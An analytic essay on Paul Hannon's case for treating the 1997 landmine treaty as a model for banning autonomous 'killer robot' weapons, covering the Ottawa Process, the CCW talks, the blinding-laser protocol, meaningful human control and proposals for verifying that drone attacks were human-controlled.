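# Paul Hannon's argument that the landmine ban is a model for banning killer robots

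## Who is Paul Hannon, and how was the landmine ban won?

Paul Hannon is a retired Canadian disarmament campaigner who argued, from 2013 on, that states should ban "killer robots", weapons that select and attack targets with no human intervention, by treaty before any army uses them. His model was the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. In a text published by Mines Action Canada on 23 April 2013, he wrote that once a mine is in the ground, no human controls who the target is or when it explodes, and that the world had waited for a global crisis before acting on mines. He also took from that treaty a method for making a new one, which Mines Action Canada in 2018 called a "game plan" against killer robots.

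### From aid work to arms treaties

Hannon came to landmines after about 15 years in the Canadian aid sector. In the 1990s he worked for Oxfam Canada, which ran projects in parts of Latin America and Africa where mines were a constant obstacle. As he recalls in *The Legacy of the Fight to Ban Landmines and Cluster Munitions*, a humanitarian mission to Rwanda in February 1995 made him want to do more about mines, and he began to volunteer for Mines Action Canada. This coalition of Canadian aid, peace, labour and human rights groups, formed in 1994, was the Canadian member of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. When governments came to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign the treaty, Hannon helped visiting campaigners get around the city to speak at schools and churches and to meet politicians and reporters.

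About six months later he left Oxfam to become the first executive director of Mines Action Canada, whose official biography of him dates the move to July 1998. The negotiations were over by then, and he gives no indication in his own account that he attended them. His first-hand knowledge is mostly of the later work of persuading states to join the ban, clear their land and destroy their stocks.

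Before he turned to killer robots, Hannon had also seen the landmine campaign's method work for cluster munitions. These are bombs or shells that scatter dozens or hundreds of bomblets, many of which fail to explode and leave what amounts to a minefield. Under Hannon, Mines Action Canada helped found the Cluster Munition Coalition, launched in 2003, and he was in Oslo in December 2008 when 94 countries signed a treaty banning the weapon. Casey-Maslen (2010), in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, notes that for both landmines and cluster munitions, a single state started the process, a core group of committed states backed it, and a conference outside the United Nations adopted the text.

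In 2011 Hannon led the merger of the landmine and cluster munition campaigns and became vice-chair of the joint governance board. In 2012 Mines Action Canada and six other organisations founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and Hannon served as its treasurer and on its steering committee. He retired in July 2023, after 25 years, and Mines Action Canada (2023) named Erin Hunt, a former youth volunteer, as his successor.

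### Autonomous weapons, the law of war and the CCW

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Campaigners call it a "killer robot" or a "fully autonomous weapon". Since 2013, diplomats have settled on the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", according to Human Rights Watch's *Growing international movement against killer robots* (2017). An ordinary armed drone does not qualify because a person at the controls picks the target and decides when to fire, as Steve Goose, then head of the arms division at Human Rights Watch, explained in IPS's *Global Campaign to Ban Killer Robots Models Landmine Treaty* (2013).

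International humanitarian law governs how parties to a conflict fight, while the UN Charter covers whether a state may go to war at all. *Frequently asked questions* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), names distinction, proportionality and precaution as the main principles for the conduct of hostilities. Distinction means that attackers must direct their fire at combatants and military objects and spare civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain, and precaution obliges commanders to take all feasible steps to avoid such harm. These rules apply to every weapon, but states sometimes also ban a particular weapon by treaty.

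The usual UN forum for that is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which dates from 1980. UNMAS, the UN's mine action service, explains that the convention itself holds only general provisions, while separate protocols contain the bans and restrictions. Protocol II deals with mines, and Protocol IV, adopted in 1995, banned blinding laser weapons before any army had fielded them. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, from the UN disarmament office (UNODA), explains that any member state may propose a protocol on a weapon that the existing ones do not cover, which makes the CCW a natural place to take up a new weapon.

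But the CCW works by consensus, so any member can block a text by firmly opposing it. The rule still applies to autonomous weapons, which states have discussed there since 2014. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* quotes the mandate of the CCW's expert group, which must formulate its results "by consensus". Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported that in November 2026 states extended the talks by two years without a firm commitment to rules. Landmine campaigners had faced the same consensus rule thirty years earlier.

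### The Ottawa Process

Anti-personnel mines were cheap and almost every army had them. *The Ottawa Process and the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty* (2009) estimates that tens of millions were in the ground in about 70 countries, and that more than 100 governments held another 100 to 200 million in stock. In October 1992 six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. *International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, a short history written for the Nobel Peace Prize that the campaign shared in 1997, names them as Handicap International, Human Rights Watch, Medico International, the Mines Advisory Group, Physicians for Human Rights and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation.

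Governments first tried to deal with landmines through the CCW. France called in 1993 for a conference to review the convention, and in May 1996 the members agreed on an amended Protocol II, which tightened the rules on using and transferring mines but did not ban anyone from having them. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Ottawa Treaty*, some 40 countries at the conference wanted a total ban and 57 wanted only limits, so a ban would have lost a vote too. Because the conference worked by consensus, the 40 could get only what the most reluctant states would accept.

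Canada's delegation responded by inviting the pro-ban states to a strategy meeting in Ottawa that October. Fifty states took part in full and 24 more observed. They endorsed a declaration that, according to the summary Canada sent to the UN, called for a legally binding ban at the "earliest possible" date (United Nations, *Letter dated 16 October 1996 from the Representative and Ambassador of Canada*, 1996). In the closing session on 5 October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, asked every government to return before the end of 1997 to sign such a ban.

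Almost nobody had expected this. Jody Williams, who coordinated the campaign, writes in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines* (1999) that even the truly pro-ban states "were horrified". She explains persuasively why the move worked. These governments had just declared in public that they wanted a ban, and Axworthy had attached a date to the declaration, so refusing would have meant admitting that they had not quite meant it.

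They also had a draft treaty to negotiate over, which the Austrian delegation had brought to Ottawa. Austria sent it around the world in November. In December the UN General Assembly urged states to conclude a ban as soon as possible, with more than 150 votes in favour, none against and 10 abstentions. A core group then steered the work, initially made up of Austria, Belgium, Canada, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland. Most of these are middle powers, states without great military weight that can still convene and lead a negotiation.

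Maslen and Herby (1998), who served on the ICRC's delegation, give the fullest account of the next nine months in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*. In February 1997, 111 governments met in Vienna to comment on the Austrian draft. In April, 121 met in Bonn to discuss verification and disagreed. Some wanted inspections like those in disarmament treaties, while others thought a clear prohibition mattered more and that heavy verification might discourage states from joining. In June, 156 states met in Brussels, and 97 signed a declaration listing what the treaty must contain, starting with a comprehensive ban on use, stockpiling, production and transfer.

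Only states that had formally supported that declaration could vote at the final conference, which Norway opened in Oslo on 1 September; others could attend as observers. If the conference could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority could decide. The Ottawa Process thus removed the veto both by changing the voting rule and by limiting the vote to governments that already accepted the main point.

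The United States asked for exceptions for Korea, for anti-personnel mines packaged within mixed weapons systems, and for mines it kept on other countries' territory. The conference refused all three. A report by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, credits the African delegations with holding out for an immediate ban without loopholes. They made up about a third of the participants, and some came from the worst-mined countries in the world. The South African chairman, Jacob Selebi, ended the talks ahead of schedule, and the conference adopted the treaty on 18 September.

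On 3 and 4 December 1997, fourteen months after Axworthy's speech, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa. It needed 40 ratifications and entered into force on 1 March 1999. China, Russia and the United States did not join. This kind of process lets willing states go ahead but has no way to bring in the rest, so its defenders have to argue that a strong rule without the largest armies is better than a weak one that includes them.

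### Who contributed what

The campaign groups brought evidence from their staff, who worked in mined countries and treated the injured. *From Landmines to Algorithms* (Kamnerdrat, 2026), a paper by a master's student at Peking University that draws on earlier scholarship, reports that campaigners also commented on legal drafts during the negotiations and put pressure on governments at home. In France, for example, Handicap International stirred up enough public anger to help move the government from the Conference on Disarmament, another UN forum with a consensus rule, to the Ottawa Process. The campaign had also hoped for wording that expressly bound rebel groups as well as states, but the treaty has none.

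The middle powers supplied what only governments can. Canada set the deadline, Austria wrote the drafts, and South Africa provided the chairman. Austria, Germany, Belgium and Norway hosted meetings.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) worked more quietly. Its neutrality kept it from publicly attacking particular governments, as the campaign could, but it had access to ministries and armed forces that campaigners often lacked. It also helped to solve the problem of how long states should have to clear their mines. Badly mined countries could not finish in ten years, but an open-ended duty would have lost its urgency, so the ICRC proposed keeping the ten-year deadline and letting states apply for extensions, as the treaty does.

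Most of this history comes from people who took part in it. Williams led the campaign, and Maslen and Herby worked for the ICRC, so one would expect them to rate the partnership highly. Maslen and Herby also acknowledge that luck played a part. Diana, Princess of Wales, who had campaigned against mines, died the weekend before the Oslo conference opened, and the world's press followed the subject to Oslo.

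### What the treaty bans and requires

Under Article 1 of the Ottawa Treaty, as reproduced in UNMAS's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, each member undertakes "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines, or to help anyone else do so. Maslen and Herby point out that no earlier treaty of humanitarian law had forbidden the development of a weapon. Members must destroy their stockpiles within four years, except for the minimum number of mines they need to train deminers, and clear mined land within ten years, subject to extensions. States in a position to help must support the care and rehabilitation of victims. Members must report every year to the UN Secretary-General, and they may not exempt themselves from any article. They may leave on six months' notice, as several European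 states have since done, but a state at war when the notice runs out remains bound until the war ends.

The ban covers anti-personnel mines, which Article 2 defines as mines designed to go off through "the presence, proximity or contact of a person" and capable of disabling, injuring or killing someone. A charge that a soldier fires by remote command falls outside the definition because the victim doesn't set it off. The definition also excludes mines designed for vehicles, even those fitted with a device that explodes when somebody tampers with them. The CCW's amended protocol had used a narrower definition, covering mines "primarily designed" to be set off by a person. The ICRC and the campaign fought to remove "primarily" because it would let a government claim that an obvious anti-personnel mine had a different primary purpose.

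One proposal that failed in Oslo is particularly relevant to killer robots. Australia wanted to exempt mines whose effects could be confined to combatants. The other delegations rejected this, partly because they believed that no such mine existed or was in development, so they never had to decide how to treat a mine that could distinguish combatants from civilians.

### A new campaign on the old pattern

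Seven organisations met in New York on 19 October 2012 to set up the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and launched it in London on 23 April 2013. By then its steering committee had nine groups, including Mines Action Canada and Human Rights Watch. The launch statement of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013) called for a pre-emptive ban on the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, meaning a ban agreed before such weapons have been used in war. It quoted Hannon on the lesson of landmines: "we should not wait until there is a global crisis before taking action".

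The new campaign also involved many of the same people. Williams spoke for it, and its first coordinator, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, had worked on both the landmine and cluster munition treaties. A few days before the launch, Goose, who chaired the merged landmine and cluster munition campaign, told IPS that the ban on blinding lasers was a model because, like the proposed ban, it came before the weapon was in use. He said it was too early to tell which forum would take up the issue or which governments would lead, but he expected the campaign to work "in a similar fashion to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines".

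## Why did Hannon want killer robots banned before anyone used them?

Hannon made his argument piece by piece, in an April 2013 essay and then in short statements to diplomats in Geneva up to 2020. It starts from a similarity between landmines and killer robots, which, as far as he knew, no army had yet used.

### The "perfect soldier"

In the essay, which Mines Action Canada published on the day of the campaign's launch, Hannon recalls that people sometimes called the landmine the "perfect soldier". He does not explain the phrase, but they presumably used it because a mine holds its ground for years without pay, food or sleep. A mine also cannot distinguish a child from a combatant, and it can go on killing for decades after a war ends. Hannon considers landmines inherently indiscriminate because nobody controlled them once they were planted. He says the same of cluster munitions, which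 were more sophisticated and much more expensive but equally uncontrolled after release. Autonomous weapons would have the same problem, because nobody would control them once they were programmed.

The likeness is real, but it proves less than Hannon suggests. A mine is indiscriminate because no person is watching and any footstep can set it off. An autonomous weapon would also have no person watching, but it would not necessarily attack whoever came near, because its designers would at least try to make it tell targets apart. So Hannon needs a further reason to think that the machine would choose targets badly or should not choose them at all. He gave reasons for both, mostly in later statements.

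### Acting before there are victims

The 2013 essay compares three weapons by how early the world acted, or could act, against them. Mines were the first case and the worst, because armies had used them so widely before the treaty that it took years of work and money to turn an international crisis into a set of national problems. Hannon thought those remaining problems were solvable and that all the trends were good. The trends are no longer all good. HillNotes' *Executive Summary* (2026) records that in 2025 several members bordering Russia announced the first withdrawals in the treaty's history. Armies had used cluster munitions less, so he called the 2008 treaty against them "very much a preventive treaty", though it still left land to clear and injured people to support. With killer robots, states could act even earlier, before there was anything to clear or anyone to treat.

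Hannon argued repeatedly that killer robots should be banned before anyone used them. In April 2014, he told journalists in Ottawa that it is much harder to get the genie back into the bottle than to keep it there, according to Global News' *Stop killer war machines*. In a 2018 blog post that Mines Action Canada quotes, he wrote that this revolution in warfare could be stopped "before anyone is injured or killed".

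But the landmine ban came after decades of mass use, so all it shows about timing is the harm done by delay. Hannon's evidence that states can ban a weapon in advance was Protocol IV, the CCW's 1995 ban on blinding lasers. In an April 2018 statement on Mines Action Canada's site (2018), he told the CCW's members that the protocol had kept an abhorrent weapon out of use without holding back laser technology. He also pointed out that all five permanent members of the UN Security Council had joined it. Not all five have joined the Ottawa Treaty. *Lessons from Protocol IV on Blinding Laser Weapons* (2014), an unsigned Mines Action Canada memo for delegates, also credits the protocol with halting American and Chinese work on such weapons.

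*New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), an insider's account from the ICRC's legal division, describes a more complicated history. When Sweden and Switzerland proposed in 1986 to declare the use of lasers against people illegal, most governments regarded such weapons as science fiction. The ICRC then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 on the technology, the injuries and the law. The United States still opposed any protocol in January 1995.

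The arrival of the weapons ended the indifference. In the spring of 1995 a Chinese company, Norinco, offered a portable laser at an arms fair, with a leaflet that listed injuring an enemy's eyes among its main uses. A rifle-mounted American laser that could permanently blind a person from up to a kilometre away was about to go into production. Human Rights Watch published a report on the American programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense in July. On 1 September the Pentagon announced that it prohibited the use of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, and that it supported negotiations. The CCW conference adopted the protocol six weeks later.

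Hannon's precedent holds, because states agreed to ban blinding lasers before any army had fielded them. But the memo gives the treaty too much credit, since the Pentagon changed its policy before the conference opened. To reach consensus, states also settled for a narrower ban than many of them wanted. The ICRC had wanted to outlaw blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the device, but the protocol covers only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. It does not ban rangefinders or targeting lasers.

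*Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 Human Rights Watch memo that makes the same comparison at greater length, acknowledges another difference. Blinding lasers were one type of weapon and would not have changed warfare much, while autonomous weapons are a broad class that might transform it. Human Rights Watch concludes that this makes a ban more urgent. That may be right, but the difference also makes a ban harder to get, since armies lost little by giving up blinding lasers.

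According to the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), autonomous weapons are already in use and spreading fast, so it is too late for the ban before first use that Hannon wanted. The ICRC still cites Protocol IV as a model, but praises it for coming before the use of blinding lasers "became widespread", which is a lower standard than coming before their first use. On Hannon's scale, a treaty agreed now would resemble the cluster munitions ban, which followed some use and aimed to prevent much more. He counted that treaty as preventive too, so his case for acting early still holds, but he could no longer promise that a ban would come before anyone was hurt.

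### Would the existing law have been enough?

Many governments doubted that a new treaty was necessary. International humanitarian law already applies to every weapon, and Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires its members to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. Wareham (2015) records in *Report on Activities* that Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States cited these reviews as a way to assess autonomous weapons.

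Hannon gave his most developed reply in a March 2019 statement on the site of Mines Action Canada (2019). For years, he said, a small number of states had insisted in the CCW that existing law covered cluster munitions well enough. Many of the states that bought these weapons had "presumably" reviewed them under that law. The weapons passed, and some of the states used them. Later the same states agreed that a new instrument was needed and joined the 2008 treaty. Cluster munitions are also far simpler than autonomous weapons. Hannon found it hard to see how existing law could be sufficient for a weapon that was still unproven and unpredictable if it was not sufficient for a simple one.

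Hannon's argument depends heavily on states having done the reviews. He wrote "presumably" because states do not publish them, so he could not show that any particular state had carried one out. Some stocks may also have been older than the duty to review. If states skipped the reviews, the episode is evidence of neglect, and the obvious remedy would be to make them do the reviews properly.

Even if they did review the weapons, that doesn't show the law was too weak. The reviewers may have applied adequate law to inaccurate information, for example by trusting a manufacturer's figure for how many bomblets would fail to explode. Joining a new treaty doesn't amount to admitting a gap in the old law either. Human Rights Watch recounts that in the talks on blinding lasers, Sweden held that the weapons were already illegal but still wanted a protocol to remove other states' doubts.

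The cluster munitions case shows that many governments can later want to ban a weapon that passed through their ordinary procedures. That should lower confidence in a favourable review of an autonomous weapon, but it does not prove Hannon's "inevitable conclusion" that reviews alone cannot protect civilians from such weapons.

Mines Action Canada's statement to the CCW's 2016 review conference, which doesn't name a speaker, contains a better argument for that conclusion. Article 36 does not oblige states to review weapons for policing, border control or crowd control. A review is also a legal check, so it cannot settle whether people find it acceptable for a machine to kill without meaningful human control. The argument holds however well states conduct their reviews, and it doesn't depend on guessing what they did with cluster munitions.

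Hannon and his organisation wanted to keep reviews. In 2019 he said that every state should carry them out before acquiring any weapon, and that they should be more rigorous and more open. But he objected to using the CCW's time for autonomous weapons to work on reviews. Human Rights Watch (2019) made the same argument at the same meeting, calling for work on Article 36 to be "a separate undertaking".

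He also made a more modest argument, which is easier to accept. In an April 2016 statement, he noted that three treaties banning particular weapons had entered into force in the previous twenty years (Mines Action Canada, 2016). General law already covered each of those weapons, but states still thought a specific ban worthwhile. So a specific ban on autonomous weapons would not be unusual, even if the general rules did apply to them.

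### Bad choices, and choices no machine should make

In the same 2016 statement, Hannon argued that autonomous weapons were likely to choose badly because combat is so unpredictable. He said that factory robots do well because factories are predictable. Roads are less so, which is one reason driverless cars need so much more testing. Combat is the least predictable place of all, so a robotic weapon would be much more likely to fail there. The 2013 essay had made the point more bluntly, with a list of crashed planes, recalled cars, frozen computers and people sent to the wrong place by a faulty GPS device.

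This is a good reason to expect failures, but people fail in combat too. In *Rise of the Machines*, Rogers (2015), a major writing as a student at the Canadian Forces College, argues that machines with better sensors, faster computation and no fear or anger might break the law of war less often than soldiers do. If so, a ban could lead to more deaths.

Hannon had addressed this in April 2015, in a closing statement to the CCW that Mines Action Canada published. He thought some delegates underrated soldiers, who bring training, experience and morality to what they see, and he did not believe an algorithm could replicate this. He wanted robotics only to inform human decisions. He had worked with roboticists and engineers, but he offered no test or evidence for his claim about algorithms, which is a forecast about technology. This part of his case would fail if a machine could ever distinguish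 civilians from fighters more reliably than a frightened young soldier can.

Hannon's moral objection doesn't depend on how well the weapons perform. In 2016 he asked delegates whether they wanted to live in a world where algorithms or machines can decide to take a life, and he extended the objection to policing and borders. Binnington, a research associate at Mines Action Canada, spells out its implications more explicitly than Hannon does. A purely legal test might approve killer robots for use in outer space, where there seem to be no civilians to hit. Binnington would refuse even that, partly because the first approved use would make later ones hard to stop. The moral objection won't persuade someone who judges weapons only by how many people they kill wrongly. Hannon never argued for it at length and relied on his listeners to answer no to his question.

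He also worried that the "good guys" would not be the only ones to get the weapons. In 2013 he wrote that events in Libya, North Korea and Syria suggested that dictators have no trouble acquiring advanced arms, and that terrorists and criminals could follow. But these are the people least likely to obey a treaty, so a ban could affect them only indirectly, by stopping the most advanced armies from developing and selling weapons that others would then copy or steal.

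Similar reasoning helped get blinding lasers banned. In a memo, Human Rights Watch cites a 1991 meeting of experts who thought rich countries would keep the weapon to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most, and says such estimates helped convince armies that they would be better off if nobody had it. It is less clear that this logic applies to killer robots. The memo also quotes an open letter of July 2015, signed by more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers, which warned that autonomous weapons would need no costly or rare materials. That makes them more likely to spread, but also makes a ban harder to enforce.

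### Who answers for the killing?

Responsibility was the main theme of Hannon's April 2018 statement. He said diplomats had a responsibility to set limits before a catastrophe. He also said people had to remain responsible for decisions to use weapons and could not hand those decisions over to "one of our creations". If states failed to act, he warned, computer programmers could become "de facto policy makers". He did not elaborate, but the worry makes sense. Somebody has to decide what counts as a target and how sure the machine must be before it fires, and if governments set no rules, that decision falls to whoever writes the software.

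Three years earlier, Rogers had proposed to address the accountability problem by holding commanders responsible for the autonomous weapons they send out. A commander who considers firing artillery into a town must weigh the likely harm and answer for the decision, and Rogers would apply the same rule here. Commanders who knew they would bear the blame would use autonomous weapons only where the risk to civilians was small. Rogers doubts that holding manufacturers liable for defects would work, because most victims would be too poor to sue and companies would add the expected damages to the price.

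This gives investigators a person to blame, and it would probably make commanders more careful. But the comparison with artillery is weak. A commander who orders a barrage knows roughly where and when the shells will land, whereas the ICRC warns that users of autonomous weapons will often not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. Courts would have to punish commanders for deaths they could not foresee, or excuse them and leave nobody accountable. Rogers reduces the problem by also proposing limits on where the weapons may operate and what they may target, and these limits arguably matter more than the rule about blame.

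Hannon did not use landmines to make this point, but soldiers also laid mines on an officer's orders, and being able to name that officer did not help a child who stepped on one ten years later. Rogers's rule also does little to answer Hannon's point about programmers, because the commander is held responsible for the result without having chosen the criteria the machine uses to pick targets.

### Meaningful human control and the 2020 proposal

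Hannon demanded meaningful human control, which Binnington explains as a human always deciding whether to use force. Binnington distinguishes weapons by the human operator's role. With a human "in the loop", the weapon fires only if a person decides it should. With a human "on the loop", the weapon acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", nobody can intervene, and the campaign wanted to ban these weapons. Weapons with a human on the loop are the difficult cases, because the person may have too little time to judge the machine's information.

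The phrase caught on quickly. More than half of the 32 states that spoke in the opening debate of the CCW's April 2015 meeting showed interest in it, according to Wareham, though France called it "too vague" and the United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment". Three years later, Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Meaningful Human Control, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2018) reported that virtually all states wanted to keep human control over the use of force, but used different terms for it. The principle was easier to agree on while nobody had said how much control was enough.

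Wareham, then the campaign's coordinator, treated human control and a ban as the same demand. In Wareham's view, a ban is a prohibition and a duty of human control is a positive obligation, "but the result is the same". That is true only if both forbid the same things. If having two seconds to press a stop button counts as meaningful control, a duty of control would allow a good deal that the campaign set out to prohibit.

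By 2020 Hannon was asking for both, in one treaty with three parts. Speaking to the CCW's expert group by video link from Ottawa, in a statement that Mines Action Canada published, he called for:

- a general duty on states to keep meaningful human control whenever they use force;
- a ban on those weapons, among the ones that choose and attack their own targets, whose very nature raises "fundamental moral or legal problems";
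- positive obligations, meaning steps that states must take so that people keep meaningful control over every other weapon of this kind.

Hannon did not say which weapons the prohibitions would cover. He wanted to leave definitions to the negotiations, and noted that Protocol IV never defines a laser weapon.

The third part is a change from 2013, when Hannon called for a comprehensive ban on autonomous weapons. In the 2020 proposal, he accepted that some systems that select and engage targets would stay lawful, provided that people kept control of them. This brought him closer to Rogers, who wanted rules on supervision, places and targets instead of a ban. Rogers took as a model the CCW's amended protocol on mines, which had disappointed the campaign against landmines in 1996. Unlike Rogers, Hannon still wanted some weapons banned outright, but his treaty would have combined a ban like Ottawa's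 with the kind of regulation that the Ottawa Process had set out to replace.

The ICRC's 2026 proposal has much the same structure and adds some details that Hannon left open. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restrict the rest by type of target, area, duration and scale of use.

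## Does the comparison hold for a weapon defined by its software?

The Ottawa Treaty bans a physical device that deminers can destroy, whereas an autonomous weapon may be the same drone, gun or boat as a lawful one, running different software. Critics have mostly raised this difference against the campaign as a whole, but it matters a good deal for Hannon's argument because he relies so heavily on the comparison with mines.

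### Does a ban need a definition first?

Horowitz and Macdonald (2017), in *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?*, expected a ban on killer robots to be harder to get than the ban on mines, partly because nobody agreed on what it would cover. In the 1990s it was clear what campaigners wanted to prohibit, so governments could commit to banning mines and settle the definition later. It was less clear whether a ban on killer robots would include precision-guided weapons, some of which arguably choose their own targets after a person has launched them. The British government's definition covered only systems with advanced cognitive abilities, which would leave out most of what worried the campaign. Horowitz and Macdonald concluded that for autonomous weapons the definition would almost certainly have to come first.

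Journalists use the term loosely too. The Oman Observer describes one Ukrainian operation as "fully autonomous". Drones and ground robots forced Russian troops to surrender, with no Ukrainian soldiers directly in the assault. But the drones were "first-person view" models, which a pilot normally steers through a camera, so people may well have been choosing the targets from a distance.

Hannon disagreed about when to define the weapon. In 2019 he told the CCW's expert group that campaigners had learned from the cluster munitions treaty to leave definitions until governments were negotiating. In the 2020 statement for Mines Action Canada, he also cited Protocol IV, which defines permanent blindness but not a laser weapon.

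That worked because a doctor can establish blindness, but a drone leaves the same wounds whether a pilot or a program chose the victim. A treaty on autonomous weapons therefore has to describe how the choice was made, and it has to rely mostly on the phrase "meaningful human control" to do so. Horowitz and Macdonald object, with some justification, that this only moves the argument to the word "meaningful". According to the Federalist Society's *Advancements in Drone Warfare Create New Challenges*, a commander may meet the American standard of "appropriate" human judgment by limiting in advance where and for how long an autonomous drone operates, even if nobody intervenes once it is flying. In the campaign's terms, that drone has no human in or on the loop.

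Still, negotiators can settle this during the talks. In the Ottawa Process, governments that already wanted a ban argued over the word "primarily". Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that 42 countries declared in September 2025 that the CCW group's draft, though unfinished, was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 agreed. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that when the CCW then failed to launch negotiations, the sticking point was Russia's refusal to accept the word "negotiate". A government that wants no treaty can always ask for a better definition, so Hannon was right not to make a definition a condition for starting negotiations.

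### A function instead of an object

Some of the sharpest criticism has come from people who want autonomous weapons banned. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), the German political scientists Rosert and Sauer object to an argument that the campaign took from the fight against mines. Campaigners had won that fight by presenting mines as unable to tell a soldier from a civilian, and they said the same of killer robots. Rosert and Sauer note that this argument would no longer hold if the technology became able to make the distinction. It also implies that machines may kill soldiers as long as they spare civilians. They would base the case on human dignity instead, because a program has no conception of what it means to take a life and reduces the victim to a data point. To the objection that the victim dies either way, they reply that being killed by a machine rather than a person matters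 to the dying person, and even more to the society that does the killing, in which nobody would carry the burden of having done it.

This is close to the moral question that Hannon put to delegates in 2016, but the landmine ban gives it little support. A mine, too, kills soldiers without anyone deciding that they should die, but campaigners in the 1990s talked mainly about its civilian victims.

In 2020 the two researchers went on to examine the campaign's whole strategy. They used earlier work on how international norms arise to list how successful campaigns describe the problem, win allies, put pressure on governments and choose a forum. They then compared the bans on blinding lasers and landmines with the effort against autonomous weapons.

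They found that coalition-building, expert advice and lobbying carried over well, but the description of the problem did not. Mines tear off limbs and blinding lasers destroy sight, while autonomy causes no typical injury. It is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, in varying degrees and for part of a mission, so no clear line separates unacceptable weapons from acceptable ones. The name "killer robots" also made the problem sound like science fiction, which let opponents call the talks premature.

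The two researchers made three recommendations: argue from human dignity, ask for a duty to keep human control instead of a ban, and press for majority voting in the CCW before leaving it. Their comparison is limited because both of the older campaigns succeeded. It can show what the campaigns had in common but not which factors made the difference, and the researchers concede that they cannot rank those factors.

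Campaigners were already moving towards the second recommendation. The campaign had included a duty of human control in a 2019 working paper, and Hannon's 2020 proposal included one alongside its prohibitions. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) likewise appeals to states to "preserve meaningful human control over the use of force".

The Ottawa Treaty is also less of a ban on an object than the contrast suggests, because it exempts mines that an operator fires. Bonnie Docherty told the CCW in Human Rights Watch's *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems* that this exemption makes human control the test of whether a mine is banned. Docherty traces the idea to a 1907 Hague convention on sea mines, which exempted mines that became harmless an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them.

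This is a good answer to the charge that campaigners copied a treaty about objects, and it preserves much of Hannon's original comparison. The answer also applies to the "sleeping drones" that both sides have in Ukraine, which wait on the ground for hours until a target appears, according to the Oman Observer. If a pilot watches through the camera and gives the order, such a drone resembles a mine that a soldier fires, but it is much closer to the kind of mine that the treaty bans if its software attacks whoever comes past. However, Docherty's precedent doesn't cover how easily a drone can change from one to the other.

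### One drone, two programs

Suppose an army owns 1,000 small attack drones. On Monday each one sends video to an operator, who picks a target and approves the attack. Overnight the army sends the drones a software update. On Tuesday they fly to a chosen area, where the software selects and attacks targets without an operator's approval. The airframes, cameras and explosives are the same.

If the army owned 1,000 mines, an inspector could count them, watch engineers destroy them and count again, and the army could not restore them by downloading a file. An inspector who counts the drones finds 1,000 on both days. The army may lawfully keep all of them as long as it runs Monday's program, so a duty to destroy stockpiles, which was central to the Ottawa Treaty, would not require it to destroy any.

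The example is barely hypothetical. An interviewee told the news site WhoWhatWhy that drone software "can be updated across the battlefield overnight", and Ukrainian developers have apparently built the switch. SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-Powered Terminator Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* describes a test where quadcopters flew several kilometres to a set area and then activated a "Terminator mode", in which the onboard AI chose and attacked targets. A ban on transfers would have the same gap, because a company could legally export a remotely controlled drone and the buyer could make it autonomous later, as FlightGlobal's *Software regulation challenges UCAV proliferation* explains.

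Reading the code would not settle the matter. The physicist Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, thinks armed forces would reject such inspections as far too intrusive, and an army could load a different program as soon as the inspectors had left. Confirming in advance that a drone cannot attack by itself is, in his words, "virtually impossible". He proposes to check each attack afterwards instead, with a method that he and the physicist Mark Gubrud first outlined in 2013:

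1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the names of the operator and the commander. The weapon separately records its own shot or launch.
2. A computer turns each record into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single bit of the record. Nobody can work back from the code to the record.
3. Right after the attack, the station sends its code to the weapon, which stores it. This shows that the two were in contact at the time.
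4. A treaty organisation collects the codes at regular inspections. Months later, when the information no longer matters to the fighting, it asks for the original records of some attacks, which it has picked at random or because they look suspicious, and checks that they still produce the same codes.

The army keeps its secrets in the meantime, and the extra cost is small because armed forces already record their remote attacks. But a matching code proves only that nobody has altered a record, not that the army recorded every attack, and an army that meant to cheat would leave out the illegal ones. To catch these, Altmann would look for reactions too fast for a person, or for swarms that would need an implausible number of operators. Drones that blow up on their targets are harder to check because both codes are then kept in the control station, so neither can independently confirm the other.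 Such drones cause 70 to 80 per cent of front-line casualties in Ukraine, according to WhoWhatWhy. Altmann says the ways of cheating still need systematic study.

Investigators could also examine the many drones that crash or get shot down, as Kallenborn (2025) suggests in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*. A drone that cannot receive commands was almost certainly acting by itself, and one without a specialised AI chip probably was not. These tests are sensible, but neither works on the drone in the example, which has a radio link and a chip on both Monday and Tuesday. Investigators would need its flight logs, which the owner may have encrypted.

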